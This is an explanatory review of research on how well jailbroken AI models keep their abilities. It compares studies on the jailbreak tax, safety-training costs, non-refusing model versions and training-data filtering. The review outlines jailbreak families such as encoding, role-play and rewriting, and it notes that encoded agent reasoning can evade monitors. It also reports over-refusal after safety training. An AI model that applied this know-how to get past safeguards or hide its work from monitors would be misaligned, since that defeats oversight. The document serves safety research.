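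The formula counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the formula treated refusals as wrong answers, it would give a tax of 40%, even though none of the answers had become worse. Anthropic supplies the same underlying model to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted (Anthropic, 2026).

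Nikolić and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful on a question only if the model gave its answer in a prescribed format. A response that rambled without reaching a number was therefore left out of the jailbreak tax and lowered the success rate instead. Such vague answers were the most common failure in the graded studies, so the tax probably misses part of the damage. It can also mislead if a jailbreak succeeds mostly on easy questions, because the formula compares accuracy on those questions with baseline accuracy on the whole set.

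The taxes on the two main subjects aren't directly comparable. A model that has lost all ability to answer the questions can still score about 25% on WMDP by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B's baseline is 79.2%, so a jailbreak could impose a tax of at most about 68% unless it steered the model toward wrong options. GSM8K has no options to guess from, so the tax there can approach 100%.

### What the attacks cost

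Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks. Two undo the refusal directly, one by adding an instruction to the system prompt and the other by fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions and answers. The other six are jailbreaks that work around the refusal. One gives the model many example exchanges, two search automatically for text that makes it comply, one translates the question into another language, and two use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

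Accuracy losses ranged from zero to more than 90%. On Llama 3.1 70B with the system-prompt refusal, the added instruction did not reduce accuracy in biology or mathematics. Fine-tuning and the many-example jailbreak reduced it only slightly. The largest loss, on GSM8K, came from one of the rewriting jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues report it as 91% in their detailed results and 92% in their abstract.

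Accuracy losses were smaller on Claude 3.5 Haiku but still substantial, at up to 26%. Both rewriting jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the EvilMath questions. The Haiku test is the most realistic part of the study because the refusals came from a company's own safety training, but it covers only one small model. The UnicornMath filter may also slightly inflate the baseline. A model that solved a problem once won't solve it every time, so if the same attempts served as both filter and baseline, some of the 26% drop is due to chance.

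A jailbreak's success rate gave little indication of its tax. On GSM8K, one of the automatic searches and one of the rewriting jailbreaks succeeded about equally often but had very different taxes. The many-example jailbreak did little harm to accuracy but worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. The most successful jailbreaks tended slightly to have the largest taxes, but only for the largest Llama on biology.

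This differs from StrongREJECT, where the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to reduce output quality the most. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Nikolić and colleagues did not count gibberish as a success. The two studies also used different jailbreaks.

Most jailbreaks had a similarly high tax on all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and the team concluded that more capable models do not reduce it. That was a reasonable reading of three models from one family, but their abilities were not far apart, with GSM8K baselines of 82.1%, 93.9% and 95.1%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, have since found smaller losses in more capable Claude models.

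Harder questions did not clearly raise the jailbreak tax. On the hardest level of MATH, where Llama 3.1 70B's baseline accuracy was only 44.5%, one rewriting jailbreak removed more than 80% of that accuracy, and the other removed more than 40%, as did translation. But both rewriting jailbreaks had their highest tax on GSM8K, the easiest mathematics in the study. That makes sense if rewriting often loses or changes the question, because a problem with a missing number can't be solved, however easy the original was.

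A jailbroken model can also reason badly when the question is intact. In one example, a model solved a harmless problem about a worker paid in cargo but refused a version about smuggling. Given the full smuggling question under the many-example jailbreak, it wrote out a detailed solution but divided the shipments wrongly between the worker's pay rates, and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

### Reversing the refusal directly

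The two direct attacks are more useful than the other six for determining what causes the loss. If making a model refuse mathematics had damaged its mathematical ability, the damage would remain after the refusal was removed. But with the system-prompt refusal, one further instruction to answer restored accuracy to the baseline. That instruction contained no mathematics or biology, so the model must have had the ability throughout. The refusal had only suppressed it, and the losses under the other jailbreaks came from the jailbreaks themselves.

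The evidence is slightly less conclusive for the fine-tuned refusals. Fine-tuning the model again on real questions and answers also recovered most of the accuracy. But those examples came from the forbidden subject, so the training might have repaired some damage as well as removing the refusal.

The team looked for wider damage by testing the smallest Llama on subjects it had not learned to refuse. After fine-tuning to refuse mathematics, it scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, against 83.6% before. After fine-tuning to refuse biology, its score on easy competition mathematics went from 88.5% to 87.0%. The system-prompt versions did slightly better than the original on both tests. Changes this small are probably noise, and the results rule out a general loss of ability from refusals of this kind.

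### Whether safety training itself lowers ability

Refusals added for an experiment cover one subject and take a line of text or a few thousand examples to produce. A developer's safety training covers many subjects and usually happens alongside other training, so it has more opportunity to make the model less capable. EvilMath cannot show whether it does, because its baseline, UnicornMath, was measured on the same safety-trained Claude model. If safety training had made Claude worse at mathematics in general, UnicornMath scores would have fallen too, and the tax would not have reflected the loss.

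Some evidence from inside models fits the shallow alignment hypothesis. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that researchers have traced refusals to localised components in particular model families.

Benchmark scores before and after safety training are more direct evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early comprehensive study by Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The remedies they tried reduced the loss but didn't quite remove it. The survey even defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training.

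*Safety Tax* reports the largest losses in this literature, from tests on reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. In its main experiment, a model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science before safety training, which consisted of five passes over 1,000 examples. When the examples paired harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal, the average fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before any reasoning training. When the examples included long reasoning before the refusal, the average fell only to 56.3%.

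The flat refusals did make the model much safer. They cut its share of harmful answers on a 1,000-question test from 60.4% to 0.8%, while the longer examples cut it to 30.8%.

Even a loss this large may mean only that the model learned to reason less, not that it can no longer do mathematics. Training on the short examples took about ten minutes on eight processors, and every example showed only brief reasoning. If the ability remains, a little retraining on worked problems should restore most of the score. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability.

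The source of the examples may also matter. Another model in *Safety Tax* lost only one point on GPQA after training on the longer examples, which came from a closely related model. The researchers guessed that safety examples do less harm when they resemble the model's own writing. However, this model's safety also improved less, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) extends the idea by having a model generate its own safety examples. This made a very small model safer than a standard reinforcement learning method did, with comparable reasoning.

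*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison because it applied several kinds of safety training to the same models. The table gives its results for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Safety is the average of eight scores, recalculated here because some of the published averages do not match the individual scores. PPO and GRPO are general reinforcement learning methods, and the other methods were designed for safety training.

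| Safety training | Safety | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Alpha-align | 75.1 | 64.4 |
| PPO | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 82.1 | 72.5 |
| TARS | 84.4 | 72.6 |
| STAR-1 | 87.1 | 68.7 |
| SAVeR² | 94.3 | 73.8 |

Of the methods tested, the one that reduced ability the most improved safety the least. If safety always required a fixed loss of ability, the safest models would instead be the weakest. Most of the other methods lowered scores by about a point, which is hard to distinguish from chance because one of the five tests has only 30 questions.

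SAVeR² avoids most of the loss by training on safety and reasoning examples together. Let g_s be the change to the weights computed from the safety examples, and g_r the change computed from the reasoning examples. When the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety change that points against the reasoning change and keeps the rest. If the two don't conflict, g_s stays the same. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the safety part of a corrected update cannot lower reasoning performance, although smaller effects can still build up. In a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the correction lowered the score on one mathematics test from 93.1% to 90.6%.

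Their claim to have eliminated the tax is slightly overstated. Every method they tried on the 7-billion-parameter model lowered average ability, their own by 0.7 points and the worst by 5.6. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, their training raised safety but lowered the MMLU exam score from 86.6% to 85.3%. Safety training can also make a model less useful without lowering its ability. One version of their model refused 48% of harmless requests that looked risky, up from 5% before the training. Adding harmless examples reduced this to 22%.

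The order of refusal training can affect output quality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful questions and questions whose answers they did not know. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while teaching them second preserved both. Both orders used the same two kinds of training, so refusing cannot by itself have caused the loss.

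Careless training can therefore cause a large alignment tax, but recent methods usually keep it to a few points. That is too small to explain jailbroken answers that lose most of their accuracy. It could still explain part of a modest loss like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, if the baseline came from a version without safety training.

### Versions that do not refuse

Developers can make that comparison because they often train a non-refusing version of a model to test what it could do if misused. The *o3 mini system card*, which OpenAI published with a small reasoning model in January 2025, reports scores for both versions. On the MMLU exam translated into 14 languages, the released model was within half a point of the non-refusing one in 13 languages and one point behind in Yoruba. On 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the released model scored 23% and the non-refusing one 18%,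 but a gap of about five questions could easily be chance.

The card also contains less favourable comparisons. On multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, the non-refusing version scored 68%, while the released version scored at most 63%. Both versions found a published genetic sequence online in 92% of attempts. The non-refusing version also succeeded in placing an order with a DNA supplier in 92% of attempts, but the released version never did. Since the released version could find sequences online, it more likely refused to place the orders than lacked the ability, but the success rates alone can't prove this.

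These comparisons also become unusable on the subjects of most concern. The released o3-mini reliably refused long questions about creating biological threats, so its score on them doesn't measure its knowledge. OpenAI actively trained the non-refusing version to be helpful even when an answer would be unsafe, rather than just leaving out a step of the released model's training, and this could raise or lower its scores. Both versions probably share any gaps OpenAI created by filtering the original training data.

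Anthropic's figures for a later model reflect both what the model can do and what its safeguards block. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than its predecessor without safeguards, and about equal to it with them. A user would see weaker performance with the safeguards on, even though the underlying model is the same.

In some products, a weaker model may have written the answer. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 intervened during a test of long tasks, they transferred the work to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 17.6% on the transferred tasks and 22.8% on those Fable 5 handled itself. The two groups contained different tasks, so the substitution may not explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher who looked only at the answers might mistake Opus 4.8's errors for a jailbreak tax.

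Open-weight models provide some evidence from the other direction. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own non-refusing version of gpt-oss could keep its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA. However, *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that models whose refusals had been trained away differ in how much ability they lose.

Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give outside researchers access to non-refusing versions of their leading models. Researchers could use these versions as a baseline to measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks whose results they can check, such as breaking into a test computer, instead of relying on arithmetic problems about unicorns.

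## Whether the loss persists in stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much accuracy under a jailbreak as smaller ones, but the most capable model in that comparison was a Llama model from 2024. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models of increasing ability. The weakest model lost a third of its baseline accuracy on average, and the strongest lost less than a tenth.

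### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five Claude models

Most of the jailbreaks came from people attacking real products. Outside testers submitted some to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes developed others, and the team took the rest from published work. Nineteen of the 28 present the request as encoded text, and the other nine rely on role-play, injected instructions and similar techniques.

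The study used harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests of biology and general science. The models had no reason to refuse them, so the study measures only the burden that a jailbreak adds to a question, not any effect that a tendency to refuse might have on the answer.

The models were Haiku 4.5 (the weakest), Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The team tested Opus 4.6 twice because, with ordinary settings, it scored well below Anthropic's published results. The second test used maximum thinking, which lets a model reason at great length before it answers.

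A jailbreak can look more damaging than it is if the tester phrases the question badly. The team therefore asked every question in ten ways, some of which requested the answer at once and some of which requested reasoning first. For each jailbreak, test and model they kept the score from the best of the ten, and they did the same for the baseline:

loss = 1 − (best accuracy under the jailbreak / best accuracy without it)

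On GPQA Diamond, for example, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one, a relative loss of 39%. The formula for this loss is nearly the same as for the jailbreak tax, except that accuracy covers the whole test, so unanswered questions count as wrong.

No single phrasing was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and using only one would have understated the models' remaining ability by several points on most jailbreaks. A real attacker has no answer key for picking the best phrasing, so the jailbroken scores slightly overstate what an attacker would get. The baseline scores benefit from the same selection, which limits its effect on the loss.

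The table averages the published accuracies over the five tests. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy under a jailbreak | Points lost | Share of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
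| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

A jailbreak sets a model back by roughly one or two steps in this list. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still beat the Sonnet 4.5 baseline on every test.

Extra thinking accounts for part of the trend. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same percentage loss with ordinary settings. When Opus 4.6 could think for longer, its average loss fell from 11.4% to 7.7%, and its loss on GPQA Diamond fell from 17% to 6%.

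Most of the remaining loss came from CloningScenarios, a test of planning multi-step DNA cloning. On the other four tests, the best model lost 3.5% on average. On CloningScenarios, maximum thinking raised the baseline score from 75.8% to 97.0%, but the average score under a jailbreak rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the share of the baseline lost grew from 17% to 25%. CloningScenarios is the smallest test (the published percentages fit a set of 33 questions), so a few answers can change its scores substantially.

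The loss could shrink just because the baseline on a test stops rising and jailbroken scores catch up. This may have happened on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, where the baseline of the Opus models did not improve and the loss fell to zero. But a flat baseline cannot fully explain the shrinking loss, because on GPQA Diamond the loss fell even though the baseline kept rising.

### Recall, reasoning and length

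Jailbreaks lowered performance more on questions that need reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP, which mostly tests recall.

To measure how much reasoning a test needs, Zhu and colleagues compared each model's baseline score when it answered immediately with its best score when it reasoned first. The difference was about 1 point on WMDP biology but almost 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The table lists this difference alongside the losses, which come from the published accuracies, and the median number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) that the jailbreaks added to a question.

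| Test | Gain from reasoning first (points) | Median tokens added | Mean loss, all models | Loss, Haiku 4.5 | Loss, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1.1 | 1,326 | 12.0% | 33% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 1,297 | 11.6% | 30% | 0% |
| VCT (practical virology, text only) | 7.5 | 2,054 | 19.3% | 32% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 15,837 | 24.6% | 31% | 25% |
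| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 2,226 | 21.8% | 39% | 6% |

For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with ordinary settings, the ranking of the tests by reasoning gap nearly matched their ranking by loss, with a correlation of 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 the correlation was only 0.30, because that model lost about a third of its accuracy on every test. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that the relationship grows stronger as models improve. However, the correlation was only 0.6 for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which lost very little on GPQA Diamond, the test that needs the most reasoning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that five tests are too few to establish the trend.

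Length is a better predictor of the accuracy loss. Jailbreaks that added more tokens lowered accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69 across all tests and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. Encoded text tends to be long, but the relationship held both among the encoded jailbreaks (0.59) and among the others (0.72), so length was not just a stand-in for encoding. After controlling for length, how strange the text was for a model made no clear difference.

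Length may also explain some of the apparent effect of reasoning. The five tests rank in the same order by the number of tokens the jailbreaks added as by mean loss, but in a different order by reasoning gap. The jailbreaks added about seven times as much text to CloningScenarios questions as to GPQA Diamond questions, and CloningScenarios had the larger loss although it gains less from reasoning. The jailbreaks also added the most text to the tests that need the most reasoning, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. An experiment could do so by using recall and reasoning questions of equal length.

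### Whether the jailbreak competes with reasoning

Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding and following a complicated jailbreak takes up capacity that the model also needs for multi-step reasoning. Small errors in one step would then carry over into the next. This would explain why long jailbreaks worsen answers to reasoning questions, and why a model with more capacity loses less. They did not test this idea directly, but they did test whether models could read the encoded questions at all.

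Success at decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with success at the task in GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 could decode several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. This difference in decoding ability accounts for much of the gap between weak and strong models. It also explains why Haiku 4.5 had similar losses on every test, since a model that can't decode a question fails before any reasoning begins.

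However, a model that cannot decode a question cannot answer it, however much spare capacity it has. If competition for capacity matters, a model should also do worse on questions it has decoded perfectly. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models that could translate an encoding accurately still struggled to reason when they had to write their reasoning in it. This is reasonably good evidence that competition matters in jailbreaks that make the model write in an encoding, but weaker evidence for jailbreaks that only encode the question.

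The benefit from maximum thinking also fits the idea, although extra thinking could help a model decode as well as reason. The smaller losses under role-play and injected instructions have no good explanation yet. In the team's published examples, these losses dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%, while the losses from complex encodings declined more gradually. A few encodings remained hard for every model.

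### Why larger models fared no better in 2025

The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because Nikolić and colleagues tested weaker models. Their three Llama models had baseline scores of 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8% on WMDP biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2% on the biology part of the same test. The teams used different prompts and slightly different questions, but the strongest model in the older study seems to have been about as capable as the weakest in the newer one.

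The range of models is probably not the whole explanation. The baseline rose by 13 points from the smallest Llama to the largest without any clear reduction in the tax, whereas Sonnet 4 scored only 3 points higher than Haiku 4.5 on WMDP and lost much less. The jailbreaks were also very different. In the older study, the largest losses came from jailbreaks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. All 28 jailbreaks in the newer study instead apply a fixed change to the question.

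An encoded question still contains all the information in the original, so a model that is good enough at decoding can recover it, whereas a rewritten question may have permanently lost some of that information. Of the 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' set, 19 were encoded, so better models were likely to show an advantage on it. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent information loss by telling the rewriting model to change only the context and leave the question alone, but they do not report how often it did so. Lost information is therefore a plausible but unestablished cause of the large losses. Running the rewriting jailbreaks on a recent model would settle whether it is the cause.

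The studies share one type of jailbreak, an automatic search for text to add to the question. It barely reduced the Claude models' performance at any level of ability. On Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced performance on grade-school mathematics far less than a rewriting jailbreak did. Their results are consistent where their methods overlap, which suggests that the choice of jailbreaks explains more of the disagreement than the choice of models.

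The headline figures also measure different things. The 92% reported in 2025 is the loss under the worst jailbreak on one set of questions, while the 33.1% and 7.7% reported in 2026 are averages over 28 jailbreaks and five tests. The newer study used only multiple-choice questions, where correct guesses limit how large the loss can be.

In the newer study, choosing the best of ten ways of asking reduced the losses, but in most cases by only several points. This may have helped the stronger models more. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 most often did best when asked directly for the answer, while the best Opus models could make use of more elaborate instructions.

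The absence of refusals in the newer study could have made its measured losses smaller or larger. The Llama models had been instructed or trained not to answer, and some of that reluctance might have worsened their answers under a jailbreak. The Claude models had no such reluctance to overcome, which would make their losses smaller. However, Zhu and colleagues counted unanswered questions as errors, while Nikolić and colleagues excluded them, which would make the losses in the newer study larger. Neither effect seems likely to be big. In the older study, adding a single instruction to answer restored Llama's full accuracy, so reluctance alone did little to reduce it.

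Greater ability probably reduces the loss from jailbreaks that leave the question recoverable, and most models of 2024 were probably too weak to show it. It is still unknown whether greater ability also reduces the loss from rewriting.

The disagreement over task difficulty is easier to resolve, because the teams varied different things. Nikolić and colleagues compared easy mathematics with hard mathematics and found that the loss was no larger on the hard problems, but even their easiest problems take a few steps of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues compared questions that need reasoning with questions that mostly need recall, which is not the same as comparing hard with easy. For example, ProtocolQA was the hardest of the five tests for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which got a third of the questions wrong even without a jailbreak, yet the jailbreaks did not lower the model's average score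 on that test.

Model strength also matters here. The 2025 comparison of easy and hard problems used Llama 3.1 70B, which scored slightly below Haiku 4.5 on WMDP. Haiku 4.5 also showed little relationship between question type and the size of the loss. A model that often fails to understand the jailbroken request will do badly on simple and complicated questions alike, so the older result is roughly what we would expect from the newer data for a model of that ability.

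### Tasks that take many steps

People increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. If jailbreaks interfere with reasoning and the errors accumulate, performance should drop more for agents than for models answering exam questions. A preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse, then repeated the tasks under nine jailbreaks, five of which used encoded text.

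The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score with one, compared with reported losses of 8% to 15% for the same model on exam questions. The agent's losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, depending on the jailbreak. Eight of the nine jailbreaks lowered its score by more than 10%, including all four that did not use encoded text.

But the average is hard to interpret. With an encoded jailbreak, an agent would normally decode its instructions once and then work in plain language, which a monitor could read. Zhu and colleagues therefore told the agent to keep using the encoding, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the type of encoding. A real monitor would presumably have caught many of these attempts. The accuracy loss might have been even larger if the agent had used the encoding throughout. But jailbreaks designed for agents might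 have reduced the loss, since Zhu and colleagues adapted theirs from ones written for single questions, and at least one seems to have done badly because it interfered with the agent's instructions.

An earlier study, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), found almost no loss in agents. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variants bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, which were harmless imitations of real ones. Every malicious task also has a harmless version on the same topic, which provides the baseline that most studies of harmful requests lack. For example, a task about ordering a forged passport is matched with one about reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

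The researchers also used fixed rules to check most of the work, such as whether the agent had contacted the right address. They used a language model only to judge narrow points, such as whether an email was on topic, and not to decide whether a whole answer was harmful. An agent could earn partial credit.

They then tested a single jailbreak, a fixed template in plain language, on 15 models from five developers. On the malicious tasks that it did not refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, against 82.0% on their harmless counterparts. GPT-4o scored 84.2% against 89.9%. Across all 15 models, the jailbroken agents scored an average of 1.7 points lower than on the harmless tasks, though five scored higher.

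Refusals make some of these comparisons unreliable. Llama 3.1 405B still refused 92% of the malicious tasks under the jailbreak, so its score depends on the few it accepted, which may have been unusually easy. The six models that refused fewer than 5% of the tasks give a more reliable comparison, and they scored 3.6 points lower on the malicious tasks than on the twins. The evidence is more reliable still for three models that seldom refused the malicious tasks even without a jailbreak. The jailbreak reduced the score on accepted tasks from 62.7% to 61.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 75.8% to 73.0% for Mistral Small 2 and from 83.0% to 80.5% for Mistral Large 2. These are relative losses of 1% to 4%, and all three models are now old.

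The difference between 40% and a few percent probably comes mostly from the jailbreaks. Andriushchenko and colleagues used one plain-language template adapted for agents, so their agents had nothing to decode and no need to hide their work. Their tasks were also easier. An agent had to call a few tools in the right order, while the biology tasks required it to search for information, delegate work to other agents and combine the results. The plain-language jailbreaks in the biology experiment also caused large losses, so encoding doesn't explain the whole difference. The evidence so far suggests that the loss in agents can range from negligible to severe.

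Evidence from coding agents is less informative about the loss because it has no baseline. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a study in which jailbroken coding agents complied with about 75% of malicious requests in projects with several files, but at most a third of the outputs ran without changes. Compliance rates can therefore overstate how often a jailbreak produces working code. The gap may reflect the ordinary difficulty of programming, though, since the survey does not report how often the same agents' harmless code would have run.

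Adapting a jailbreak to agents may not take long. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single conversations with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents within days. That account gives no figure for the quality of the agents' work.

### Classifiers, harmful questions and newer models

Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current safeguard classifiers, so the average loss includes many that would fail in practice. Those that succeed may degrade output quality more or less than the average.

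Some jailbreaks clearly damage performance more than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two attacks of a kind that had got past an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond without the attacks and 32.3% and 49% with them, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Sonnet 4.5 had the same baseline in the later study but lost only 24% on average over the 28 jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues took the difference between their two attacks as a sign that attackers could probably find less damaging ones.

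The later study supports that concern. Its strongest automated attack reduced the best model's accuracy by only about 2%, though some complex encodings that often got past the classifiers still reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

Another limitation is that the tests use harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak reduces accuracy as much on dangerous questions as on ordinary ones, but a model might also resist a dangerous request after apparently agreeing to it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes accepted a malicious task and began using its tools, but then wrote a post discouraging self-harm instead of encouraging it, or a respectful message instead of an insulting one. Tests on harmless questions can't detect such losses. The losses may be small, since GPT-4o scored similarly on malicious and harmless tasks, but nobody has measured them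 in the strongest models.

All five models also came from Anthropic, which ran the study itself. Deliberate bias is less of a worry because the result reflects poorly on the company, since it means that a jailbroken Claude model is more useful to an attacker than earlier work implied. Models from other developers may still behave differently. For instance, they may have had more or less practice with encoded text, and decoding was a large part of the stronger Claude models' advantage. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold in other developers' models but did not check.

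No one seems to have published a replication on more recent models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) comes closest in its choice of models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on models from four developers (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, but did not compare the accuracy of the answers with a baseline.

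## Models trained without the prohibited material

Data filtering removes prohibited material from a model's training data, so a jailbreak has none to extract. But filters also remove harmless material that resembles the prohibited material, so filtering may worsen the model's answers to permitted questions.

Companies rarely release the matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models needed to measure either effect. The best-known complaints about filtering came from users who compared successive versions of an image model, but those versions also differed in several other ways.

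### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3 Medium

Stable Diffusion is a series of open-weight image models from Stability AI. Before training version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from its data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the founder, Emad Mostaque, said an open model should not be able to draw both children and sexual content, so one of the two had to be removed. Some users called this censorship, and others found that the new version was worse at drawing people.

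Stability AI conceded the second point within weeks, writing in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that "the filter dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users therefore had to work harder to get similar pictures of people. The filter had evidently removed many harmless photographs along with the sexual ones. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter to make fewer mistakes while still removing adult content, and reported that the new model produced better anatomy and hands.

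That improvement doesn't prove the filter caused the bad anatomy. Stability AI made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 on additional data, which might have improved the hands regardless of the filter. The announcement also gives no measurements.

In version 2.0, Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns the words of a prompt into numbers for the image generator. It switched from OpenAI's CLIP to LAION's OpenCLIP. Users noticed that the model no longer imitated certain artists, and some assumed that the company had deleted those artists' work. Mostaque denied this and blamed the encoder, saying that OpenAI's training data had included many artists and celebrities and LAION's had not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, also attributes the loss of artists and celebrities to the encoder, and the loss of sexual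 images to cleaning the data. The new version needed a different style of prompt as well. Someone who typed an old prompt for a portrait and got a worse picture couldn't tell which of these changes was responsible.

The dispute returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The model drew lettering well, but human bodies often came out badly deformed. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* shows results from simple prompts such as a person napping in a living room, and The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* mentions trouble with people lying on grass. Many users blamed the removal of sexual images from the training data, a theory that Techzine described as speculation.

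Stability AI's *License Update* linked the faults to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". This fits the users' theory, because a filter for sexual images would probably remove many pictures of people lying down. But the statement doesn't mention such a filter, and a pose can be rare for other reasons. The model card, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, confirms only that the company used synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". The model also had a new architecture, which the company said it was still learning how to use. The replacement model can't show whether filtering caused the faults, because *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* says the company developed the model further "instead of a quick fix".

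OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, that the company trained with identical settings while preparing DALL·E 2, its 2022 model. One learned from all the data and the other from what remained after filters removed violent and sexual images. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit content on request, but it also drew fewer women. When asked for a chief executive, it drew men almost exclusively, while the unfiltered copy drew more men than women. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, or that the filters were biased.

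These filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI had set them to catch nearly everything because it could always teach a model more later but could hardly make it forget. To correct the imbalance, it gave extra weight to the remaining images of the kinds the filters had removed most often. For example, if a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs from an equal mix, each remaining dog counts double. This brought both words back to within about 1% of their original frequency.

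OpenAI's test therefore supports one part of the Stable Diffusion users' theory, that a filter for sexual images removes many ordinary pictures of people. It didn't measure whether a model trained on the remaining images generates people with the right number of limbs. Giving those images extra weight in training cannot bring back a pose if the filter removed every picture of it.

### One image model, seven training sets

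In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model seven times, changing only the training images. The unsafe share of the training set ranged from 0% to 9.6%, and its size from 100,000 images to more than 8 million. An automatic classifier, LlavaGuard, identified the unsafe images using nine categories that include nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. Each model then generated 10,000 images, from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to bring out unsafe content, and LlavaGuard classified the results.

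The last column of the table gives the rate after the researchers trained each model further on a small set of entirely safe images.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after further training on safe images |
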